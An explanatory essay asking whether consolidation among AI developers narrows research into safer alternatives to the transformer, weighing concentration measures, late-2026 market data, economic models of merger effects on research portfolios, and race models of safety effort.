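# Does market consolidation narrow the search for safer AI architectures?

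## What the question asks and what would answer it

The architecture of an AI system is its basic design, which covers how its parts fit together, what its training rewards and how it computes an answer. Nearly all leading language models share one architecture, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A few companies build these models, and they hold most of the field's capital, computing power and senior researchers. Together, these facts raise the suspicion that these companies have narrowed the search for other designs, and that some of the designs they passed over would have been safer.

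That suspicion contains claims about markets, research and machines. Evidence for one claim may not support the others, so it helps to separate them before weighing the evidence.

### How a transformer works, and what could be different

A transformer produces text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words. Software first splits the input into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares every token with the tokens before it, scores how relevant each earlier token is, and mixes their numbers in proportion to the scores. In "The nurse phoned the plumber because her boiler had failed", attention lets the numbers for "her" take in information from "nurse". After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one,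 usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again. Training gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the probabilities fit real text. Nobody writes the rules by hand, which is a large part of why the finished network is hard to interpret.

A designer can change four parts of such a system more or less separately. The first is the network. A state-space model, for instance, carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with every earlier one. The second is the training goal. Developers can reward a system for finishing tasks, or for predicting the gist of what comes next instead of the exact words. The third is the form of reasoning. A system may work through a problem in written sentences, in lists of numbers that no person can read, or by handing it to a separate program that applies explicit logic.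 The fourth is the setup around the model, meaning the tools and memory it can use and whether a checker reviews its output before it takes effect. People who call for "alternative architectures" may mean changes to any of these, and a company that keeps a conventional network may still experiment freely with the other three.

"Safer" is even less precise. Here, a safety property is a testable feature that lowers the risk of harm, and four of them recur in this debate. A system is inspectable if people can find out from its workings why it gave a certain output. It is predictable if it behaves in new situations as it did in tests. It is bounded in action if its actions are limited whatever it computes. For example, it can answer questions but cannot send email or run code. It is provable if a mathematical argument guarantees that it stays within stated limits.

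A design can have one of these properties without the others. A question-answering system with no access to the outside world is bounded, yet it may be as opaque as any other network. A short list of hand-written rules is easy to inspect but can still do something absurd in a case its author never imagined. A proof covers only the statement proved, so a controller might provably keep a valve within its permitted range when the range itself is wrong. A transformer that writes out its reasoning in English gives people something to read (though the text may not match the computation), but if it has a company's passwords, it can get into many of the company's systems. A claim that a design is safer can therefore be tested only if it names the property. The developer usually also has to give up some performance or use more computing power to get that property.

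### Mergers, concentration, scale and imitation

Consolidation is the movement of firms, money, computing power or researchers into fewer hands. Concentration is how unequal the shares are at a given moment. A merger can make a market more concentrated, but a firm can also outgrow its rivals without one, often because of economies of scale, where the average cost of a product falls as the firm sells more of it.

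Firms with no common owner can also arrive at similar designs by independently copying what just worked. If that is what happened in AI, blocking every merger of the past ten years would have changed little about the designs.

Regulators measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of a market split among four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, whose index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. If the two smaller firms merge, their joint share is 40 percent and the index rises to 3,400. The increase of 800 is twice the product of the two merging shares, a shortcut given in the department's *Guideline 1*, part of the rules American agencies use to judge mergers. Under those rules, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated,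 and the agencies presume harm from a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which in the example drops from about 3.8 to 2.9.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the firms make. A hundred equal-sized companies would score 100, which indicates very low concentration, even if they all trained transformers. A monopolist with five research groups working on five different architectures would still score 10,000, the maximum.

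### The market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trail these three. Many are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax.

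Market concentration depends on which stage of production is measured. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed the index for each stage. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models, the largest provider had 19 percent of usage in July 2026, and the index was 1,149. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of the activity there. The index for cloud computing was 1,410. It was much higher further up the supply chain: 4,174 for the fast memory that AI chips need, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, and about 10,000 for the machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML, that print the most advanced chips.

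The OpenRouter figure probably understates concentration among developers, because it leaves out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. If those two companies were the whole market, their shares by revenue would be 62 and 38 percent, and the index would be about 5,300. That is surely too high, because it omits Google, but the gap between 1,149 and 5,300 shows roughly how much the index depends on where the market's boundary is drawn.

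*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) examines how concentration has changed over time. Starting from 36 model developers, it uses over 13,000 public documents to count reported ties, in which one company supplies, funds or works with another. The busiest tenth of companies accounted for about 80 percent of these ties. The paper concludes that concentration has risen since late 2022, even as the number of companies grew. I would not rely heavily on this conclusion, because a reported tie is not a sale and large developers attract more coverage. One of the paper's own measures, the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, also rose, which points to falling concentration.

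Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating intelligence* (2025) gives an economic account of this market in which the leading developers compete fiercely, yet the market tends towards concentration and even natural monopoly. The two parts of this account are in some tension. An earlier working paper of the same title (2024) sets out the reasoning at length. Training a large model is a fixed cost, which a developer pays before it has any customers. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost, and serving one more customer costs little by comparison. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, and one with 100 million customers only $10. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer can spread the cost over many industries. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size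 can support fewer developers.

Other forces work against this. The market is growing, and users gain little from one another's presence, unlike on a social network. Korinek and Vipra left open whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. As evidence of competition, they noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4, and many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs.

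Later figures fit both halves. At the end of 2023, products that ran on OpenAI's models took 69 percent of spending on generative AI. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, so the market had not tipped to its early leader. The market had also grown, with the two companies' combined run rate rising from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). But staying at the front has become very expensive, and few newcomers could take on even a fraction of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments. EconoTimes reported that these total $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the company's customers can leave at any time.

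### Three links and a rival explanation

The suspicion is right only if the market is consolidating, consolidation narrows exploration, and the designs lost as a result are safer than the transformer. Exploration here means research effort on designs other than the one that currently works best. Someone who gave each of the three claims a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument a 34 percent chance.

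Consolidation is the easiest of the three to check. It would be supported if fewer firms held a growing share of revenue, computing power or senior staff over several years, with the market defined the same way throughout. New entrants at the frontier and frequent changes of leader would count against it. The evidence so far is mixed. Akimitsu counts frontier models by the firm that released them and finds an index that stayed near 500 from 2022 to 2026, which shows no consolidation. But the money needed to compete has risen steeply.

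The claim that consolidation narrows exploration is harder to establish because it is about cause. The main rival explanation is that the field converged on transformers because they work. Developers had found that performance improves predictably as they add computing power and data, which, as Korinek and Vipra note, makes a large investment less risky. Small firms have as much reason as large ones to prefer the lower-risk option. The sixteen developers that overtook GPT-4 competed fiercely and still kept to the standard design.

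Causation may even run the other way. In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that concentration results from the technical path, because progress came from scaling, and few firms had enough capital and infrastructure to scale. If so, designs would become more uniform as markets became more concentrated, even if no merger or dominant firm had ever closed off a line of research. A correlation between the two would then be weak evidence that consolidation narrows the search.

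"Because they work" is an incomplete explanation, however. The 2026 position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* attributes part of the momentum to shared tools and benchmarks, and warns that the field may have settled on a local optimum, a design better than similar ones but not the best available. Economists call it lock-in when a design stays dominant because of past investment in it, even if another would be better. Lock-in can happen among a thousand small firms, so it does not support the claim about consolidation, but it does mean that today's performance gap is a poor guide to what a neglected design could do with equal funding.

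Timing would help to separate these explanations. If variety fell before the market concentrated, consolidation cannot have caused the fall. If firms dropped unusual projects soon after being bought, while similar firms that stayed independent kept theirs, that would be good evidence that consolidation was the cause. The rival explanation would be stronger if universities and neolabs (young companies funded mainly to do research) choose transformers even when they have the means to try something else. It would also be much harder to blame consolidation if the largest firms run most of the unconventional work. However, most leading developers described their architectures quite freely until late 2022 and then became secretive, so a fall in published variety might reflect secrecy rather than less exploration. Outsiders without industrial computing power also cannot easily check what the leaders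 claim, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes.

Market data cannot show whether the neglected designs are safer. Engineers could test this by comparing a neglected design with a transformer of similar ability on one specific property, then repeating the comparison at larger sizes. An advantage that persisted would support the claim that the design is safer. The claim would be much weaker if the advantage shrank with scale, if the design sacrificed so much capability that nobody would use it, or if developers could get the same property by putting a transformer inside a more restrictive system. Some neglected designs may well be less safe. For example, a network that reasons in numbers no person can read would remove the written reasoning that people can now inspect.

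## Economic models of which research paths firms choose

A company that buys a rival may close the rival's unusual project, keep it, or put more money into it. Economists have built models to predict which it will do, mostly with industries such as pharmaceuticals and defence in mind. Many of these models deal with how much firms spend on research, while others deal with which approaches they fund. These portfolio models make different predictions about mergers because they make different assumptions about the industry, several of which are easy to compare with AI.

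### Lock-in without a dominant firm

In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model of lock-in. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a property economists call increasing returns to adoption.

Suppose the technologies are petrol cars and steam cars. Half of the buyers value a petrol car at 10 and a steam car at 8, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Every earlier sale of the same kind of car adds 0.1 to its value, because mechanics learn the engine and more filling stations open. While sales are close, buyers choose the kind they prefer. Once petrol leads by more than 20 cars, its added value from past sales outweighs the 2-point difference in taste, so even people who prefer steam buy petrol from then on. A chance run of buyers with the same taste will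 eventually give either petrol or steam such a lead.

The better technology may not win. Steam cars might have improved twice as fast with each sale, but each buyer compares the cars as they are at the time and ignores how the purchase affects later buyers. Nobody in the model owns either technology, and every buyer is small. In related models by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, technologies have owners, who can sell below cost at first to build a lead. A rich owner can do this for longer, which is one way concentration could matter.

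Arthur's buyers choose between technologies that already exist. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) studies the researchers who would have to develop the alternative, and finds that they invest too little in technologies that will become useful only later. *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (Kortum, 2012) illustrates this with electric cars. Before a mass market existed, an improvement to an electric car could not earn much. By the time customers came, somebody else would probably have produced a newer improvement and would collect the profits.

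A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. If the market for an alternative is ten years away, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that someone supersedes today's invention, its inventor has only an 11 percent chance of still holding the best version when customers arrive. The public keeps most of the benefit because later inventions build on the early one, so the inventor's expected reward is far smaller than the invention's value.

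Acemoglu finds that diversity among researchers partly remedies underinvestment in alternatives, because some researchers will work on an alternative that interests them even if it doesn't pay. Consolidation could weaken this remedy by leaving fewer managers to decide what researchers work on. But it could also reduce underinvestment, because a firm that expected to make the later inventions itself would keep more of the return on the early one. So underinvestment in alternatives is not by itself an argument for having many small firms.

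Competition can even make the problem worse. Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus (2017) modelled firms that race towards quick returns. As Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar sum it up in *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios* (2019), firms in this and similar models concentrate on projects that are relatively easy, safe and highly profitable. ("Safe" here means likely to succeed, not unlikely to do harm.)

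In a simple example, two firms each choose between two projects. The easy project is worth 10 and is certain to succeed, whether one firm or both work on it. The hard project is worth 8 and has a 50 percent chance of success. If both firms choose the easy project, each wins it half the time and expects 5. A firm that switched to the hard project would expect only 4, so neither switches, and the expected total is 10. A single owner of both firms would put one team on each project and expect 14. *The Effect of Competition on R&D Portfolio Investments* (2012) reports a similar pattern, in which firms facing more competitors put larger shares of their budgets into projects for mature markets.

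### What a merger drops

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) states the opposite prediction most clearly. It starts from a proposed merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. The merger would have cut the number of firms supplying the Department of Defense with aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. The Department of Defense paid for most of the research itself, so officials had little reason to fear that the amount of research would fall. Their main concern was that firms would pursue fewer different approaches.

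In Letina's model, several identical firms try to solve the same problem and choose which approaches to fund. Only one approach will work. All are equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to develop. Every firm that funded the right approach obtains the innovation, and these firms then compete for customers. Funding a cheaper approach saves money, but the firm will share the market with more rivals if the approach works. In equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing only its own choice, more firms develop the cheap approaches than the expensive ones.

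Letina proves that having fewer firms reduces, or leaves unchanged, both the variety of approaches and the amount of duplication, where several firms pay for the same approach. With less variety, it is less likely that anyone finds the answer. Reducing duplication saves money, but it also leaves fewer firms selling the innovation, which tends to keep its price high. Fiercer competition between a given number of firms increases variety and reduces duplication. Letina also shows that firms always fund too little variety in a large class of markets where they sell identical goods and do research to cut production costs. A merger that makes the firms more efficient may not reduce variety.

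This example uses invented numbers and, unlike Letina's model, lets the approaches differ in their probability of being right. Approach A is right with probability 0.6 and costs 1. Approach B is right with probability 0.3 and costs 1.3. They cannot both be right, and with probability 0.1 neither is. If neither of two rivals innovates, each earns 4. If only one innovates, it earns 9 and the other earns 1. If both innovate, each earns 5. A merged firm earns 12 if it innovates and 9 if it doesn't.

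| Decision | Gain if the approach is right | Expected gain | Cost | Worth funding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival considers A, which the other firm funds | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 1 | Yes |
| A rival considers B, which the other firm does not fund | 9 − 4 = 5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 1.3 | Yes |
| A rival considers B, which the other firm funds | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 1.3 | No |
| The merged firm considers A | 12 − 9 = 3 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 1 | Yes |
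| The merged firm considers B | 12 − 9 = 3 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 1.3 | No |

Both rivals fund A, and exactly one of them funds B. The merged firm funds A once, since a second attempt at the same approach adds nothing, and drops B. Spending on research falls from 3.3 to 1, and the chance of an innovation falls from 90 to 60 percent. Of the 2.3 that the merged firm saves, 1 had paid for the duplicate attempt at A and 1.3 for a different approach. A rival gains more from B than the merged firm would because a sole innovator takes 3 of its competitor's 4 in profit, and the merged firm has no competitor.

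The merger eliminates B only if B costs between 0.9 and 1.5. Below that range the merged firm would keep B, and above it even the rivals would not fund it. The result depends more on the assumption that only one approach can be right. Suppose instead that A and B succeed or fail independently. For a firm that already funds A, B then helps only when A fails and B works, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The expected gain is 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, less than half of what B costs. Both rivals therefore fund A and neither funds B, so a merger can't reduce the variety of research. This second case is closer to that of an alternative to the transformer, which has to compete with an architecture that already works.

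We now return to the original numbers and suppose that B is the safer design. Whenever B turns out to be the right approach, the public gains 6 in avoided accidents, mostly among people who are not customers. The expected gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which is more than the cost of B, but the table omits it because no firm receives it. The rival that funds B does so for 1.5 in private gain and would do the same if B were the more dangerous design, so competition preserves the safer design here by luck. If B cost 1.6, the rivals would abandon it too, although the public's expected gain alone would cover the cost.

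B is only 0.4 short of being worthwhile for the merged firm. The firm would fund B if liability law, a subsidy or customers willing to pay for safety passed on to it a little over a fifth of the public's gain. In this example, that would help B as much as blocking the merger would.

In other models, variety depends less on the number of firms. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz found conditions in 1987 under which the number of approaches doesn't depend on the number of firms. If price competition eliminates profits whenever two firms succeed, an extra project is profitable only if every other project fails, regardless of who owns them. Moraga-González and colleagues report that Richard Gilbert's later model allows several approaches to the same problem, and that mergers in it usually, but not always, reduce the number of projects.

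### Expertise that stays inside the firm

The firms in Letina's model have no history, whereas the leading AI developers have spent years learning to build transformers. Lensman (2025), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*, builds a model around such experience. Lensman starts from the observation that the five American public companies that spend the most on research now account for 22.5 percent of US research spending, nearly double their share a decade earlier.

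In the model, a firm assigns its scientists to one of two technologies. The rate at which the firm improves a technology is

(λ × the firm's own past progress + σ × public knowledge) × η × number of scientists,

where λ and σ measure how much the firm learns from itself and from others, and η is how productive research on that technology is. Progress on one technology doesn't help with the other. At first only the old technology exists. Then a new one arrives with a higher η, so that it can grow faster in the long run, but with little knowledge behind it.

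Established firms are no worse at the new technology than newcomers are. They are simply much better at the old one, so switching costs them more. Lensman deliberately leaves out competition for customers, and no firm in the model holds back research to protect an existing product. Concentration means that the same total number of scientists works in fewer, larger teams. The results come as six propositions, which in words are roughly these:

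- Proposition 1: If every firm works on the same technology, concentrating the scientists makes the economy grow faster, because large teams build more quickly on their own results.
- Proposition 2: Research on a technology is worth more to a firm the more it has already improved that technology, and the more it will work on it in future.
- Proposition 3: While the economy is moving to the new technology, a firm joins in only if its knowledge of the new, relative to its knowledge of the old, is above a cutoff. The more experience established firms have with the old technology, the higher the cutoff.
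- Proposition 4: A move to the new technology is possible only if knowledge of it starts high enough relative to knowledge of the old. Over a middle range of starting points, the economy can go either way, depending on what firms expect other firms to do. More experience with the old technology raises the starting point that a move requires.
- Proposition 5: Concentration makes the move harder if firms discount future profits heavily, and easier if they are patient.
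- Proposition 6: If the move is worthwhile for society, a planner would put more of the established firms onto the new technology at the start than the market does. If it isn't, the planner would usually put fewer there.

Propositions 1 and 5 together explain how concentration can speed up research and still prevent a change of direction. Large teams advance further in the old technology before the new one appears, which gives them a reason to stay with it. They would also make faster progress in the new technology, which gives them a reason to switch, but that benefit comes later, so impatient firms give it little weight.

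Lensman's numerical example shows how established firms influence which technology new firms choose. The old technology supports growth of 2 percent a year and the new one 2.5 percent. The new technology takes over only if knowledge of it starts at no less than about 87 percent of knowledge of the old one. By the model's formula, newly founded firms prefer the new technology when this ratio is above about 79 percent. If the ratio starts at 83 percent, new firms choose the new technology, but experienced firms keep improving the old one, and their discoveries become public knowledge. The ratio then falls below 79 percent, and firms founded later choose the old technology too. In this example, greater concentration raises the 87 percent threshold, so it can prevent a new technology from taking over when it otherwise would have.

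Patent records and the history of mRNA vaccines fit the theory, but applying it to safer AI requires care. In Lensman's model, the "old" technology adds AI to existing products such as office software and internet search, while the "new" one is a more radical application such as automated drug discovery. Both could run on a transformer. The only advantage the model gives the new technology is faster long-run growth. A design that was safer but permanently less capable would therefore not count as the new technology, and even the model's planner would have no reason to adopt it.

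The theory also requires expertise to be specific to one technology. That is plausible for a program built on explicit logic, but less so for a state-space model, whose developers use much the same chips, data and training methods as developers of transformers. The model also treats each firm as too small to affect the industry's direction, and Lensman leaves large firms to future research. But three companies lead AI, and any of them could expect others to follow if it changed its research direction.

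### When a merger brings more breakthroughs

*The Effect of Mergers on Innovation* (Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2025) reaches a more favourable view of mergers by adding uncertainty about whether an innovation is possible. Two firms explore the same research avenue. Effort produces a breakthrough after a random time if the avenue is good, and never if it is bad. Neither firm knows which is true, so both become more pessimistic as time passes without success. After a breakthrough, everyone knows the avenue is good, and one follow-up product becomes possible, which competes with the original. A merger changes three things.

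The cannibalization effect reduces the number of follow-ups. Suppose that the original product earns 100 alone, but once a follow-up appears, the original earns 50 and the follow-up earns 30. An independent rival would develop the follow-up if the research cost less than 30. A merged firm would never develop it, because its total earnings would fall from 100 to 80.

The appropriability effect makes the breakthrough more likely. For a firm with a competitor, a breakthrough earns 100 only until the follow-up arrives, and the competitor may be the one to sell that follow-up. A merged firm keeps everything that the breakthrough leads to, so it will go longer without success before giving up.

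The informational effect of a merger brings the breakthrough forward. When two rivals grow doubtful about a research avenue, each slows down, hoping to learn from the other's success, at no expense, that the avenue is good. A merged firm has no rival to wait for, so it works at full speed until it stops.

The merger's benefit depends on how confident the firms are at the start. Under the model's formulas, with the profits above and the research cost and discount rate from one of the paper's examples, the merged firm stops when its confidence in the avenue falls to 18 percent. The rivals' effort falls toward zero as their confidence approaches 25 percent. If the avenue is in fact good and the firms begin at 30 percent, the rivals have a 20 percent chance of finding the breakthrough and the merged firm has a 47 percent chance. If they begin at 90 percent, the chances are 96 and 97 percent,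 so the merged firm has almost no advantage, but it still blocks the follow-up. Das and colleagues conclude that authorities should be more lenient when feasibility is very uncertain and stricter once a credible path exists.

Das and colleagues' example of rivals slowing down is Google, which had built advanced language models such as LaMDA but delayed selling consumer products based on them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google followed with its own chatbot, Bard, within months. The speed of Google's response fits the idea that one firm's success informs the others. The example is weaker evidence for mergers. Das and colleagues attribute the delay to uncertain demand, but their model is about uncertain feasibility. A competitor also ended the delay, and nobody knows whether a merged Google and OpenAI would have moved sooner.

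Das and colleagues also warn that research on past mergers may be biased against mergers, because studies can detect lost substitutes more easily than lost breakthroughs. When a merged company cancels a substitute for an existing drug, investigators can find the cancelled project and see which product it would have competed with. If two rivals both give up on an uncertain avenue, investigators have no named product or obvious market to look for. The warning is reasonable, but it applies equally to the fear that mergers hinder the search for safer AI, since an architecture that nobody built because a merger closed off the research would be just as hard to detect.

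In the model, the benefits of a merger depend heavily on both firms exploring the same avenue. If they explore different avenues, and success on one doesn't make success on the other more likely, the appropriability and informational effects weaken. The merged firm may then take longer to develop its second product than a rival would have. The model fits a merger of two companies pursuing the same alternative to the transformer better than it fits a transformer company buying a firm with a different design.

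In the model, each firm can see the other's research, but leading AI developers now disclose little about theirs. Das and colleagues expect hidden effort to weaken the informational effect without removing it. They also cite work by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu in which firms cannot see one another's failures and waste money on the same dead ends, which a merger would prevent.

### Mergers that favour the less profitable project

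In Letina's model, a merger removes the most expensive approaches. Moraga-González and colleagues find that a merger can instead move money towards a neglected project. In their model, firms divide research money between two independent projects that differ in profitability, difficulty and value to society. The firm that succeeds at a project takes all the profit from it.

When a firm puts more money into one project, it reduces its rivals' chances of winning there, which the paper calls business stealing. This also makes further investment in the other project more expensive, so the firm tends to do less there and its rivals' chances improve, which the paper calls business giving. Separate firms ignore both effects and crowd into the more profitable project. After a merger, the two partners stop competing with each other for that project and shift money to the less profitable one. Firms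 outside the merger may move the opposite way, but in the paper's main model total investment in the less profitable project still rises.

The merger moves research towards the less profitable project. Consumers gain if firms keep a smaller share of that project's value than of the other's, because more of its benefits go to others. Consumers lose if firms keep a smaller share of the more profitable project's value.

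The model implies that a merger would help a safer design with modest profits and large public benefits, but it assumes that projects don't compete for the same customers. The paper's examples of research areas are branches of medicine, such as oncology and dermatology, where a success in one leaves profits in the other intact. A safer general-purpose AI model would take customers from its owner's existing one, which brings back cannibalization. The result applies better to safety work in a separate market, such as an industrial machinery controller with mathematical guarantees.

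Total research spending is a poor guide to which research paths firms choose. In *Mergers and R&D Investment*, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2026) show that a merger can raise or lower spending, depending on how firms compete, how likely research is to succeed and how quickly its cost rises. When the merging firms differ, total spending can rise even while one division cuts its research. An AI company could therefore truthfully report a larger research budget after an acquisition while shrinking the more unusual of its two programmes.

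### Which prediction applies

Which model applies depends largely on whether the problem already has a solution. Letina's result is most relevant to open problems for which few approaches can work and nobody knows which, such as how to prove that a very capable system stays within limits. Losing an independent research group working on such a problem reduces the chance of finding the answer. Language modelling already has a solution that earns tens of billions of dollars a year. The models of Arthur, Acemoglu and Lensman fit this case better, and in all of them an alternative can go unfunded even when no firm dominates.

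The effect of a merger also depends on which companies merge. Two companies that both train conventional transformers have almost the same research portfolio, so merging them would mainly reduce duplication. When a transformer company buys a firm with a different design, the buyer has more reason to shelve the design if it would replace a product the buyer already sells than if it would serve new customers. The buyer's existing expertise is another reason to shelve the design, especially if the design shares little with transformers.

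Patience matters both in Lensman's model and in Acemoglu's, where the reward for an alternative comes late. A company with large cash reserves can wait ten years for that reward, but one that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power needs revenue much sooner, and would still need it if the industry had twice as many firms. This is some reason to think the cost of competing at the frontier narrows the search more than mergers do, though none of these models tests this directly.

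Finally, another firm may develop a design that one firm drops. *Mergers and Investments in New Products* (D'Annunzio, Jullien and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two of three firms merge, the third has a stronger incentive to innovate, because it expects weaker price competition if it succeeds. This outsider may still do less research than before if the merged firm does more. The paper also takes the direction of research as given, so even an outsider that does more research need not try anything different. A neglected architecture would survive a merger only if some outsider wanted that particular design and could pay for the researchers and computing power to develop it.

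## Economic models of competition and safety effort

If Letina is right that more firms try more designs, a less concentrated AI industry would be more likely to find a safer design. But having more competitors may also make firms rush, and a rushed firm may skip safety work on the design it already has. The portfolio models leave this out because firms in them choose what to work on but not how carefully to do it.

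### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

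A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is large, skill usually decides who wins, so a team gains little by taking more risk.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

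s = μ / (en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ / (en).

This holds when μ is less than en. When μ is larger, every team chooses complete safety.

With μ = 1 and an enmity of e = 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The formula uses only the product of the number of teams and their enmity, so five teams with an enmity of 0.2 would be as safe as two with an enmity of 0.5. An antitrust authority would therefore need to know both how many firms there are and how much each loses by coming second. OpenAI, for example, still earns tens of billions of dollars a year while behind Anthropic.

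Knowledge changes the result. If teams know only their own capability, strong teams take precautions and weak ones gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows: its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 0.5:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
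|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams make the race safer in one case, when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that encouraging teams to merge is usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

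Public rankings of AI models put the industry closer to the bottom row. Korinek and Vipra calculated from one November 2024 ranking that users comparing answers from the top two models would prefer the leader's only about 55 percent of the time. OpenAI had also repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took first place. The timing of these updates is good evidence that companies raced on release dates, though it doesn't show that they cut safety work to do so.

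### What the race model leaves out

In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because speed is useful only for beating rivals. A real monopolist may have other reasons to hurry, such as debts to repay or a share price to support.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) models a race for one prize over many rounds. Developers who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback, and developers copy successful strategies. If the prize is close, developers who ignore safety tend to win, although this conflicts with society's interest only at certain levels of risk. If the prize is far off, society would sometimes be better off with more risk-taking, because caution delays the benefits. These patterns hold for both two developers and several, so in this model the length of the race matters more than the number of firms.

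All the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* work with the same technology, so μ is fixed. For AI architecture, the lack of a choice between technologies is the model's most important omission. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage, which amounts to choosing a design with a higher μ. A market with more firms might be better at finding such a design.

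For example, if e = 1, μ = 1 and no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Suppose a different design would raise μ to 5, at which even five teams take full precautions, and only a five-team market has any chance of finding it. The larger market is then safer overall if that chance is above 37.5 percent. This threshold favors the larger market because it assumes that every team adopts the new design. A team that could win more easily by cutting corners on the old design would have a reason to go back to it.

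### Fewer firms, more money

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, see safety arguments for and against concentration. Competitive pressure might lead developers to release products faster and spend less on safety research, so concentration could help firms take account of the risks they create, partly because a firm with a larger market share bears more of the industry's losses. If an accident destroys public trust in AI and costs the industry $50 billion in sales, a firm with a fifth of the market loses $10 billion, while a monopolist loses the full $50 billion.

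But firms can compete fiercely before a market becomes a monopoly. Vipra and Korinek warn that firms trying to capture the whole market may release unsafe models quickly. If one or a few firms win, they no longer face market pressure to maintain quality, a flaw in one widely used model can do damage throughout the economy, and the winners have more influence over their regulators. Vipra and Korinek therefore want regulators to set safety standards for the most capable models, much as they would for a public utility.

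Monopoly profits can also pay for faster progress. On $100 billion of sales, a firm with a 5 percent margin has $5 billion left for its next model, while one with a 40 percent margin has $40 billion. A monopolist may not spend the money that way, because a better model would mostly replace sales it already has. Firms with thin margins can borrow instead, as the leading AI developers have done on a vast scale. Monopoly profits matter most when investors become nervous and a firm has to pay for research out of its own earnings.

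### Who is rewarded for safety

Much of the benefit of safety work goes to outsiders, as with the safer design in the merger example, and firms earn nothing from that benefit in either kind of market. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and prevents $40 million of expected harm, of which $3 million would fall on the developer, $9 million on its customers and $28 million on everyone else. A developer that counts only its own losses won't take the precaution, whether it has ten competitors or none. If customers can see the difference and will pay for it, the developer's gain rises to $12 million and the precaution is worthwhile. If they can't see it, a court could also make the precaution worthwhile by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders. Even if victims could prove only half of their losses, the developer would save $14 million in damages by taking the precaution,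 on top of its own $3 million.

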